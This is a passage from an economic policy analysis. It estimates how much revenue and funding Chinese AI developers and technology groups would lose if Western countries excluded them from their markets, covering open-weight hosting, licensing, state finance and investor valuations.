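Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance reports AI sales abroad, so this estimate of the narrow case uses deliberately high assumptions. Alibaba sold RMB12.4bn of AI-related products worldwide in the June quarter, a total that includes model sales and computing that customers rent to run their own AI. If a tenth of those sales came from abroad, the top of the range that the Goldman Sachs estimate allows, and half of the foreign sales came from the coalition, a narrow exclusion would stop about RMB0.6bn of sales in a quarter. At the group's overall gross margin of 40% in the year to March 2025, the lost gross profit would be RMB0.25bn.

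In the wide case, foreign sales are all of International E-commerce, half of Global Wholesale and a tenth of cloud revenue. They total RMB39.6bn, or 15% of the group's revenue. If half came from coalition customers, a wide exclusion would stop RMB19.8bn of sales a quarter and reduce gross profit by RMB7.9bn.

ByteDance's revenue is not public, so the calculation assumes $200bn a year, which would make its 2025 profit a quarter of its sales. It also assumes that 30% of revenue is foreign, that half of that foreign revenue comes from the coalition, and that gross margin is 50%, between Alibaba's 40% and Tencent's 2025 margin of 56%. For the narrow case, it assumes AI sales of $1bn a year in the coalition, a generous figure that is around five to seven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together probably earn there.

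| | Alibaba, narrow | Alibaba, wide | ByteDance, narrow | ByteDance, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One quarter | One quarter | One year | One year |
| Coalition sales lost | RMB0.6bn | RMB19.8bn | $1bn | $30bn |
| Gross profit lost | RMB0.25bn | RMB7.9bn | $0.5bn | $15bn |
| As a share of capital spending | 0.4% | 12% | 0.7% of $70bn, or 1.7% of $30bn | 21% of $70bn, or 50% of $30bn |
| As a share of the AI division's costs | 1.4% | 46% | No figure | No figure |

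The last two rows differ because neither measures model development exactly. Capital spending includes data centres that serve paying cloud customers, and the AI division's costs include running and promoting consumer apps. By either measure, the wide ban would cost Alibaba about thirty times as much as the narrow one.

Even the wide figures probably overstate the lasting damage, because a group that leaves a market also stops paying for delivery, marketing and staff there. Alibaba's international commerce division made an adjusted loss of RMB2.1bn in the year to March 2026 and RMB15.1bn the year before, so closing it would have left Alibaba with slightly more money for models. AliExpress has since made an operating profit, in the June quarter, but Alibaba still reported losses across International E-commerce in September. The division's strong profits come from its wholesale business, some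 of which is Chinese.

If ByteDance's foreign operations were as profitable as its Chinese ones, the lasting loss from a wide exclusion would be about 15% of its profit, or $7.5bn a year. That is 11% of the larger spending plan and 25% of the smaller. The actual loss could be lower if ByteDance is still spending heavily to expand TikTok Shop.

A wide exclusion would noticeably reduce Tencent's profit, but the company could afford it. If every foreign player lived in a coalition country, losing them would have cost Tencent about RMB43bn of gross profit in 2025, equal to 18% of its operating profit. That loss is more than the minimum of RMB36bn that Tencent has promised to invest in AI in 2026, but only about a quarter of its capital spending in the first nine months of the year.

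### Does income at home make the groups immune?

A narrow exclusion would barely affect the groups' current budgets. The argument that domestic income makes them immune is weaker for their future sales, access to computing and other products.

The groups hope to earn back their data-centre spending through cloud computing. In its annual report, Alibaba describes "significant opportunities" outside China, both with foreign customers and with Chinese companies expanding abroad. A Chinese carmaker that runs Qwen in its German factory would count as a coalition customer. Alibaba also plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Tencent attributes part of its 35% cloud revenue growth in the third quarter to international expansion.

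These businesses are growing quickly from a small base. In May, Alibaba expected annualised revenue from its model and application services to pass RMB10bn in the June quarter and RMB30bn by the end of the year, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). If coalition customers accounted for 5% of the year-end figure, they would pay about RMB1.5bn a year, or $220m. That is a small sum for Alibaba today, but its revenue from AI-related products has more than doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row, reaching RMB17.9bn in the September quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* (2026).

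Lee gives a reason why the lost growth might matter more than the lost sales. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell a new data centre's capacity to customers worldwide, while Chinese groups sell mostly in a home market where price wars keep AI services cheap. A ban would confine them to that market and weaken the commercial case for new data centres, although it would not stop a group from building them if its managers regard AI as essential to their shopping or advertising business.

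Overseas data centres also let Chinese groups rent chips that they can't import. The American rule of 16 November on remote access to such chips targets this route, and shares in Tencent and other Chinese cloud providers fell after the announcement. But the rule is an export control, and its effect would be the same if Tencent sold nothing in the West. If Europe closed its market, a group that had built a data centre in Frankfurt for European AI customers would have to find another use for it or sell it.

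If a group is short of chips, a ban on selling AI services could even help its research. Tencent said a year ago that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business because it kept chips for its own use instead of renting them out. A group in that position could move capacity from customers it can no longer serve to training, as long as it could still use the chips where they are located.

The greatest danger to the groups is that a narrow ban might widen. The line would be hard to draw because the groups are building AI into almost everything they sell. Tencent has put an AI companion into its game Honor of Kings. In October Alibaba launched an AI tool that runs a merchant's shop, including its advertising and customer service. If a merchant used such a tool to write an AliExpress listing, regulators would have to decide whether a shopper in Madrid reading it was using a banned AI service.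 The answer might be yes under the import rule that Trager and colleagues proposed, which covers goods whose supply chains embody AI.

European and American governments can also restrict these products in other ways. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case against AliExpress, one of Alibaba's main foreign businesses, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In 2025 it provisionally found that the site had failed to deal properly with the risk of illegal content. The case does not concern AI, but it means the Commission already has an open dispute with an Alibaba business. Alibaba also warns investors that sanctions and export controls could limit its ability to buy technology and to offer products based on it.

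A small chance of a wide ban would matter more to these groups than the certainty of a narrow one. On the figures above, a narrow ban would cost Alibaba RMB0.25bn a quarter. If its managers saw a one-in-ten chance of the ban spreading to everything Alibaba sells, the expected extra loss would be about RMB0.8bn, three times as much. The ratio is about the same for ByteDance.

A wide ban is also a better bargaining tool than a ban on a specialist developer's models. Most of the sales it threatens, such as those from TikTok, AliExpress and Tencent's games, don't depend on a frontier model, so a group that stopped developing one could get nearly all of them back. In the deterrence condition, C is therefore close to the full loss.

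A group can only act on that calculation if the coalition readmits companies individually. Otherwise, a wide exclusion could at most give the groups a reason to lobby their own government. Checking that a group had stopped would be harder than checking a specialist, because the group's data centres also serve shopping, video and advertising.

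## Why does wide use of Chinese models in the West earn their developers so little?

Western companies use Chinese models far more than the estimated sales of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on the marketplace OpenRouter (Gordon 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Developers measure and bill use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a million tokens make roughly 750,000 words.

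Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and customers pay whoever runs it. The developer earns money only if it runs the model itself or has a contract with the company that does. Moonshot has begun to insist on such contracts, which could eventually narrow the gap between use and revenue.

### Where the customer's money goes

Suppose an American travel company wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions. It starts by downloading a model's weights for free, usually from the public library Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for example, lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the software free of charge.

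The company then trains the model further on its own records. It pays its engineers and whoever owns the computers, but the developer again receives nothing.

Finally, the company has to run the model. If it uses its own servers, its only costs are "GPUs and energy", the co-founder of an AI measurement company told Gordon. Otherwise it pays a host such as Fireworks AI, a Californian company that charges customers to use models it runs on its own infrastructure. The host keeps everything left after paying for chips and power, unless it has a separate agreement with the developer.

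Many hosts can offer the same model, so they compete on price. Demirer counted 27 hosting companies in early 2025 and 90 by late that year, most serving mainly open models. More than 40 now offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. DeepSeek can sell access to the model too, but it would struggle to charge much more than competitors that didn't pay to train it.

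### What the House committees learned from three companies

The House committees' investigation gives the most detailed account of how American companies use these models. It began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what they had said to the Chinese providers (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. By November they had reviewed documents, written answers and internal model evaluations, and had consulted American AI developers, federal agencies and academics.

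Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, especially as Airbnb's chief executive had already spoken publicly about using Qwen. The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track.

Airbnb told Gordon that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all open-source, and ran them through approved US-based service providers. Its payments therefore go to American companies, and Alibaba would receive a share only if one of them had agreed to pay it.

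DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, Yeni Şafak reports. Its chief technology officer says it gives "lower-level work" in coding to Moonshot's Kimi. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), DoorDash also checks model files for tampering before using them. That suggests it handles at least some of the weights itself, in which case it may not be buying anything from the Chinese developers of those models.

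All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers bought access from a provider. But Uren points out that the committees did not estimate the cost of running an open model on private machines, so a company that does this may save much less.

Cursor is a different case because there was a commercial agreement. It built its coding model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The K2.5 licence allowed free commercial use but required companies with revenue above $20m a month to display the model's name prominently. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and someone at Moonshot, apparently on its training team, posted an accusation and then deleted it.

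Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial collaboration" and that Fireworks' agreements ensured compliance with the licence, according to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. The public statement included no sum. Moonshot may have earned something from Composer 2, but any payment probably came from Fireworks and could be tiny compared with what Cursor earned. SpaceX bought Cursor in August at an implied value of $60bn.

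### What the OpenRouter figures measure

News stories about the popularity of Chinese models mostly rely on OpenRouter's weekly rankings. The October figures below come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) and Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. The November figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026).

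| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Top-ranked Chinese models | Top-ranked American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |
| 19–25 October | 188 trillion | 93.5 trillion (50%) | 22.5 trillion (12%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |
| 23–29 November | 252 trillion | 165.9 trillion (66%) | 13.9 trillion (6%) |

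The percentages do not add up to 100 because the national totals cover only the top-ranked models, nine of them in November. In the last week, the American total included only two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came tenth with 4.33 trillion tokens, just behind a Z.ai model with 4.37 trillion, so it was left out. Much of the apparent fall in American use that week may reflect which models made the list.

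The rankings also cover customers worldwide, so they don't show Chinese models' share of use within the coalition. The July figure for American firms is a closer measure, and so is the House report's finding that 60% of the tokens Americans sent through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own sales, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. The committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company running one on its own machines never appears in the billing records. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, and they may be more willing than a typical bank or hospital to choose a cheap Chinese model. The data could therefore understate or overstate the use of Chinese models across the economy.

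Heavy use of a Chinese model can bring in little revenue. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November, two-fifths of all tokens on OpenRouter. DonanımHaber puts its average price at about $0.0094 per million tokens that customers send and $0.65 per million that the model writes. If the model wrote 5% of the tokens, customers paid about $4m for the week, split among more than 40 hosts. At the $50 per million that Anthropic charged for Fable in July, the written tokens alone would have cost $250m. In late October, the third most used model on OpenRouter was one from the Chinese developer MiniMax that was listed as free.

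The same effect appears in OpenRouter's own income. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the company's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March, as Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use to more than half.

### Who would pay for a ban on open-weight models?

American hosts appear to earn more from open models than the Chinese developers earn in the West. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) quotes Cynthia Zhang, a venture capitalist, as saying that Fireworks has passed $1bn in annualised revenue, or more than $83m a month. MiniMax probably earned about $31m worldwide in June. The comparison is rough because the Fireworks figure is an investor's statement and covers everything the company hosts, including models that aren't Chinese. Fireworks also has to pay for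 computing.

If a coalition banned these models, hosts would lose sales and their customers would have to switch to other models. A developer that received nothing from the hosts would lose nothing directly, so free use adds nothing to C in the deterrence condition.

Losing access to Chinese models could be a considerable burden on Western customers. Coinbase's chief executive says the American cryptocurrency company halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models. Switching back might double its bill. The House committees expect replacing models that companies have already built into their products could take months of work.

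If Chinese models were banned, most customers would probably look for another open model. Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data to estimate how users respond to price changes among the ten most used products. A 10% price rise for one product raised the use of another by about 1.3% if both were open or both were closed, and by less than 0.1% otherwise. A ban is a far larger shock than a price change, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that users would try open models from Meta, Nvidia or Thinking Machines Lab before paying for a closed one.

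Uren considers the American open models worse than the Chinese ones. A halt could widen the gap, because coalition members would stop building more capable models while Chinese developers continued. Western companies would then give up more each year by obeying the ban and have more reason to lobby against it. If outsiders noticed, they would lower p, their estimate of the chance that the ban would last.

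Renamed copies on private servers are hard to trace, so enforcement would fall mainly on the hosts, which advertise what they sell. American law may be a further obstacle. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, cites an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information.

### Developers have started to charge

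Free use of these models may not last. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 under a new licence. Businesses that sell direct access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates earn more than $20m a year. The licence exempts finished products with the model built into a feature, and services that only pass requests on to another host, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

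Airbnb could still run K3 on its own servers without paying Moonshot, but Fireworks couldn't sell access to it without a deal. Few customers are likely to run K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts told Reuters that running it would be too expensive for most companies. As models get larger, more customers will need a host, and Moonshot can charge the host.

Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters in August that the discussions were at an early stage. The companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see the data or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms,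 and Alibaba was seeking such agreements with major users of its new open-source model.

Microsoft's customers didn't have to wait for those talks to get K3. They could already buy it from Fireworks through Microsoft's Foundry service three days after Moonshot released the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

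More than ten hosts sell K3, including Together AI, DigitalOcean and Modal, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an article from Tencent's technology news service. Several of them run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot pays none of the computing cost. Most charge about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. There is no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices, but competition has clearly lowered them less than it has lowered prices for DeepSeek's model.

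A developer can profit more from a share of a host's sales than from selling access directly. Suppose American customers spend $1m on a Chinese model. The table is based on the gross margins of MiniMax and Z.ai for direct sales, and on the assumption that collecting a host's payment costs almost nothing.

| How customers get the model | Developer's revenue | Developer's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
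| They run it on their own machines | $0 | $0 |
| They buy from a host that owes the developer nothing | $0 | $0 |
| They buy from the developer | $1m | $180,000–$260,000 |
| They buy from a host that shares 30% of its sales | $300,000 | Almost $300,000 |

If hosts sold $500m a year of one developer's models to coalition customers on those terms, the developer would receive $150m. That would cover about a quarter of a research and development budget the size of Z.ai's. Z.ai's present sales to coalition customers were estimated to cover about 5%, assuming those customers bought half of its API services. No Chinese developer is known to earn anything like $150m from foreign hosts, but direct sales are a poor guide to what a developer might lose to a ban in a few years.

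Charging also makes a ban easier to impose. A download may not legally count as a transaction, but a contract with an American host clearly does. Webster and Xu point to a rule that lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions with companies from adversary countries, and to sanctions lists that forbid Americans from doing business with the companies on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable and illegally acquiring Nvidia chips. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from copying.

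Developers can also keep a model closed and sell it only through their own service. Alibaba has tried this with its most advanced version of Qwen, which customers could get only from its cloud. A ban would then stop all of the model's foreign sales. Beijing may also restrict foreign access for its own reasons. The House Committee on Homeland Security says Beijing has reportedly considered doing so for the most advanced Chinese models. If Beijing had already cut a developer off from Western customers, the coalition would have little left to ban.

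How much developers can charge depends on how readily users switch to a cheaper open model. Lisk's estimates suggest that users switch fairly easily between open models, and output from Moonshot's K3 costs 17 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* considered the long-term viability of these business strategies uncertain. Moonshot has reason to be careful, because its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so few users that the company opened the later ones.

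If the revenue grows, it will mainly make a ban more likely to constrain the developer's budget. Unless the agreement let a developer keep selling its existing models, little of this revenue could reward it for stopping, because the revenue comes from general-purpose models.

### What developers gain besides money

Free use of its models brought Moonshot recognition. Webster and Xu write that almost no one in the United States had heard of the company until programmers began using Kimi over the past year or so, and in July it reached the front page of the New York Times. Webster and Xu think this recognition may bring in customers and investors. Moonshot raised more than $2bn in May and is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. A ban on hosts would not undo this, and it might even draw more attention to the models.

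Hosts also serve customers Moonshot can't. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. A ban would remove this extra capacity in coalition countries, but also most of the customers who needed it.

Chinese developers get only part of the feedback that Western use of their models produces. Programmers publicly report faults in open models and publish improvements, which developers anywhere can read. But the detailed record of what users ask and which answers they accept stays with the host or the customer. Fireworks AI describes how Cursor used feedback from its own product to improve Composer 2, which helped Cursor but not necessarily Moonshot. Moonshot evidently wants more data than it gets now, since access to data is one of the unresolved issues in its talks with the American cloud companies.

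Using open models in Chinese factories may produce more valuable data. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), China's strategy relies on collecting specialised data from manufacturing and robotics, and cheap open models speed up that collection. Closing Western markets would not affect that data, because the factories are in China.

Developer habits may matter more in the long run. A programmer who learns to build with Qwen may choose it again in their next job, and software written for one model can be awkward to move to another. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". China has overtaken the United States in monthly and total downloads from Hugging Face, according to Just Security. A long ban would weaken these habits in coalition countries,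 at least among companies that obeyed it.

Free Chinese models also reduce what American companies can charge. In testimony to the same US-China commission, Lohn (2026) argued that they undercut the market for American AI services and weaken US leverage as a supplier to the world. A ban would protect American companies from this competition at home, but not in countries outside the coalition, where Z.ai is already courting governments that want to run models on their own hardware and worry that Washington might cut off access to American ones.

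## Who pays for Chinese frontier AI, and could market exclusion reach that money?

Foreign customers pay for very little of MiniMax's model development. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax earned about $12.7m in gross profit from them, equal to 4% of the $296.9m it spent on research and development. The company met its cash needs mainly by raising money.

A ban on sales would hurt a specialist developer most if it also drove away the developer's funders, because shareholders provide most of the specialists' money. State funds and banks have begun to provide more than they used to. The large technology groups rely mainly on domestic earnings, though they now also borrow and sell shares.

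### How fast the direct effect is growing

MiniMax's sales have risen quickly since June. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, put its annualised revenue at about $800m in August, according to Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*. Suppose the foreign share of revenue and the gross margin stayed at their first-half levels, and MiniMax kept spending on research at its first-half rate of $594m a year. The direct funding effect would then be much larger:

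$800m × 60.8% × 17.9% = $87m of gross profit a year

$87m ÷ $594m = 15%

Both the 4% and the 15% are upper bounds, because some foreign customers are outside the coalition. If the coalition's share of revenue is 39%, as estimated earlier, the figures are 3% and 9%. The August figure is probably also too high because the calculation assumes that MiniMax's research spending, which more than doubled in the year to June, then stopped growing.

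Rhodium's $800m figure is also uncertain. MiniMax's accounts imply annualised revenue of roughly $370m in June, so either sales grew by nearly half in each of the next two months or Rhodium's figure includes something the accounts don't, such as prepaid subscriptions.

Z.ai has grown even faster. It told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $1.8bn. Rhodium estimated $1.6bn for August, twenty times the January level, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). The table uses the $1.8bn figure and assumes that API services still provide 86.5% of revenue at a 24.6% margin.

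| Sales lost to a ban | Share of research spending, on booked sales for January–June 2026 | Share of research spending, on annualised revenue in August |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, all foreign sales | 4% | 15% |
| MiniMax, estimated coalition sales | 3% | 9% |
| Z.ai, if coalition customers buy a fifth of its API services | 2% | 12% |
| Z.ai, if they buy half | 5% | 30% |

The effect of a ban is growing because revenue is rising faster than research spending. In the year to June, MiniMax's revenue rose by 283% and its research spending by 139%. If that continued for another two years, a ban could remove a large part of what either company spends on models. A coalition that waited would gain leverage over these developers, but they would also be more capable by then. Revenue may not keep outpacing research spending, since both companies have raised enough money to increase their research budgets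 sharply.

Sales matter much less for the Chinese industry as a whole. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecast in September that China's AI firms would spend RMB932bn ($139bn) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7bn. That is less than 8% of the forecast infrastructure spending, and a ban on model sales could remove no more than that, even if every customer were in a coalition country and cost nothing to serve.

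### What the state pays for

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China investigated Chinese models and concluded that leading developers keep operating at heavy losses with help from the state. They identified state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing as channels for that help. The channels differ greatly in size, and the largest sums go mostly to hardware.

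National funds have the biggest headline figures. The third phase of the national chip fund, which Beijing set up in 2024, has registered capital of RMB344bn. A separate national AI fund, set up in 2025, has about RMB60bn. Shareholders usually pay in this committed capital over several years, and the chip fund's money goes mainly to companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

DeepSeek's fundraising shows that the state can end up investing far less than expected. In May 2026 China Daily reported that DeepSeek was seeking more than RMB50bn and that the state chip fund was in talks to lead the round. WireScreen, which traces Chinese ownership records, examined DeepSeek's shareholders in August, and its *Built and Owned* (2026) puts state ownership at 0.28%, all held by a national AI fund. At the RMB350bn valuation mentioned in May, that stake would be worth about RMB1bn, or 2% of the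 sum DeepSeek wanted. But the other investors reportedly accepted shares without votes, so the state has the only outside vote in the company for a very small investment.

Local governments invest mostly through venture funds. State-owned capital made up 82% of the new money committed to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Only some of it reaches AI companies, and very little reaches frontier developers. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes a study of 1,863 government venture funds from 2000 to 2023, in which AI-related firms received 23% of the investment. There were 1.4 million such firms, and only a handful build frontier models.

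Moonshot has the largest known state holding of any specialist, except perhaps StepFun, whose new share register WireScreen did not yet have. None of the thirteen registered shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. But WireScreen traced the funds among them to their own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund had the most, at 7.4%. Rhodium values Moonshot at 50 times its annualised revenue of about $1bn, which would make the 18.1% worth some $9bn. The eighteen bodies probably paid far less, because much of the value comes from the rise in Moonshot's price since they invested. China Daily reported in May that a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and the state-owned phone company China Mobile had also become shareholders.

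State bank lending is smaller but easier to measure. Z.ai's bank loans rose from RMB690m to RMB2.22bn in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's from $35m to $134m. Most or all of these loans are unsecured. Neither company names its lenders, but China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* describes the banking system as state-dominated and lists it among the four main sources of finance for AI and related technology. Z.ai lost RMB2.07bn in those six months, so a bank that lends to it without security must be counting on future share sales, much faster growth or official support. Banks might therefore become less willing to lend if investors lost interest.

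Developers seem to receive little in direct cash grants, which Chinese companies normally record as other income. Z.ai's other income for the half-year, including interest on its bank deposits, was RMB41m, less than 2% of its research spending. MiniMax's other income and gains were $8m, less than 3% of its research spending. These figures wouldn't include subsidised computing and electricity, which reduce a company's costs instead of adding to its income. There is no reliable total for those subsidies. Some of the computing comes from public centres such as the one that the state-owned Beijing Jingneng Power runs in Beijing.

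Z.ai's accounts also give a rough limit on how much public buyers contribute. Its gross profit on installed models, which large enterprises and public institutions buy, was RMB49m in the first half of 2026, or 2% of its research spending. Public bodies may also buy API services, but Z.ai does not report those sales by type of customer. Installed models earn a higher margin than API services (38% against 25%), so a ministry that wanted to support Z.ai could do so quite efficiently by ordering more of them. But sales of installed models fell by a fifth over the year as Z.ai became more selective about projects.

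### Who pays for the chips

State financing covers more than 60% of investment in chips and servers, according to a Finance.ua article about Rhodium's research. People often cite this figure as evidence that the Chinese state pays for Chinese AI, but it can't apply to the RMB932bn of infrastructure spending that Rhodium forecasts for 2026.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent RMB208bn on capital investment in the first half of the year, and Alibaba and Tencent spent another RMB132bn in the September quarter. ByteDance plans to spend about RMB200bn over the year, according to the lower of two accounts of its budget. These four private groups would account for about RMB540bn, or 58% of Rhodium's total, without counting the last quarter for Alibaba and Tencent. Some of the equipment they buy has nothing to do with AI, but it is hard to see how the state could be paying for 60% of the total. The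 60% estimate may instead cover outside investment in companies that make chips and servers, or count state bank loans to private groups.

State money dominates parts of the hardware industry. Tsing Micro, an AI chip start-up, raised more than RMB2bn in late 2025 in a round led by Beijing Jingneng Power, according to Caixin Global's *Tsing Micro Raises Over 2 Billion Yuan in State-Backed Round* (2025). MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that Beijing reserves its heaviest support for semiconductors. Rhodium expects this to continue, with any larger state investment going to chips rather than frontier developers.

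Hardware funding helps developers indirectly, by making computing cheaper or more plentiful. Z.ai now runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and says its cost per token has fallen 80% since the start of the year. It credits much of the saving to its own engineering, so not all of it comes from state funding. But a ban on Z.ai's sales would not directly affect the chip funds, which would keep making computing cheaper for the company.

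Lee points out that state support provides money but not customers. Lacking customers matters less to a government that wants the models regardless of what they earn than to a company that hopes to make a profit. Such a government could keep a programme going for years without many sales.

### What private investors pay for

The two listed specialists have received far more money from shareholders than from customers. Z.ai raised HK$31.4bn (RMB27.2bn) in a share sale in July 2026, and it spent RMB2.13bn on research in the first half of the year.

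| Developer | Money raised or sought in 2026 | Compared with annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | HK$31.4bn from a share sale in July | More than six years of research at the first-half rate |
| MiniMax | HK$9.5bn from a share sale and HK$6.5bn from convertible bonds in July | About three and a half years of research at the first-half rate |
| Moonshot | More than $2bn in May; preparing a Hong Kong listing | Research spending not public |
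| DeepSeek | Sought more than RMB50bn for its June round; reportedly preparing a second round and a Shanghai listing | Research spending not public |
| StepFun | A January round with Shanghai state investors; reportedly preparing a Hong Kong listing | Research spending not public |
| ByteDance | A $29.6bn loan that American banks arranged | 42% of a $70bn equipment budget, or nearly all of a $30bn one |

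Z.ai needed money quite urgently before the July sale. At the end of June it had RMB3.99bn in cash, enough for about eleven months of research at the rate it was then spending. The RMB27bn from the sale would extend that to more than seven years at the same rate, but Z.ai will spend much faster because investors expect it to use the money.

The specialists also depend on the large groups. According to WireScreen, Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, and Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with a 12.6% stake. Although both groups build competing models, their money from games and online shopping in China already pays for some of the specialists' research. A wide exclusion would leave both groups with less to invest.

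DeepSeek differs from the others because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it out of his own hedge fund and still holds 81.6% of the company. The outside investors in the June round, who include the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD, reportedly can't sell their shares for five years. Under those terms, they couldn't take their money back if Western markets closed, but they could refuse to invest more.

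Elsewhere private money is scarce. Stan writes that investors put $12.4bn into private Chinese AI companies last year, compared with $285.9bn in the United States. Liang has said that DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told the New York Times that financing would probably matter more than chip shortages in the long run. If he is right, pressure on investors could restrain Chinese developers more than pressure on their customers.

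### Would closing the market scare investors away?

Closing Western markets could give leverage over Chinese developers by lowering investors' expectations of their growth. Rhodium estimates that Moonshot is valued at 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, and considers the two Chinese valuations excessive. Investors paying such prices must expect enormous revenue growth, and Western companies are among the customers most able to provide it. A ban could therefore reduce the price of a developer's shares, and its next share sale would raise less.

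MiniMax's July share sale shows how large this effect might be. The company sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each. If investors value it in proportion to its revenue, and the coalition supplies 39% of that revenue, a ban would reduce the price to about HK$163. The same number of shares would then raise HK$5.8bn instead of HK$9.5bn, a shortfall of about $475m, or 80% of a year's research spending. By comparison, the gross profit MiniMax would lose on the same customers is 9% of a year's research spending, even at August's sales.

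The shortfall would arise only once for each share sale, while the lost gross profit would recur every year. MiniMax could also make up the difference by selling more shares. It would have to sell 58 million, which would give the new investors 16% of the company instead of 10%. Existing shareholders would dislike this, but the founder, Yan Junjie, held 72.1% of the votes when MiniMax listed, so he could accept the dilution on their behalf.

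The actual fall in share price could be larger than 39%, because price wars keep AI cheap in China and investors may therefore expect most future profit to come from abroad. It could also be smaller, because anyone who buys shares in a Chinese AI company in 2026 knows that Washington might act against it and has presumably allowed for that in the price.

A ban could hurt MiniMax sooner because of its convertible bonds. If holders don't exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, the company must repay HK$6.5bn (about $830m) in 2027, equal to about 1.4 years of research spending at the first-half rate. Nobody would exchange them at a share price of HK$163. But MiniMax may have to repay them even without a ban, since the exchange price is 25% above what investors paid for ordinary shares in July.

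Apart from the bonds, a ban would affect funding slowly. MiniMax had $1.3bn in cash and investments in June, and the July sales added about $2bn. If its research spending keeps growing as fast as it did in the past year, the money will last until the first half of 2028, even if the company repays the bonds. A ban imposed today would reduce its research budget before then only if managers started saving early, which they might do if they expected to raise less later. Z.ai, with twice as much new money, could wait longer to cut back.

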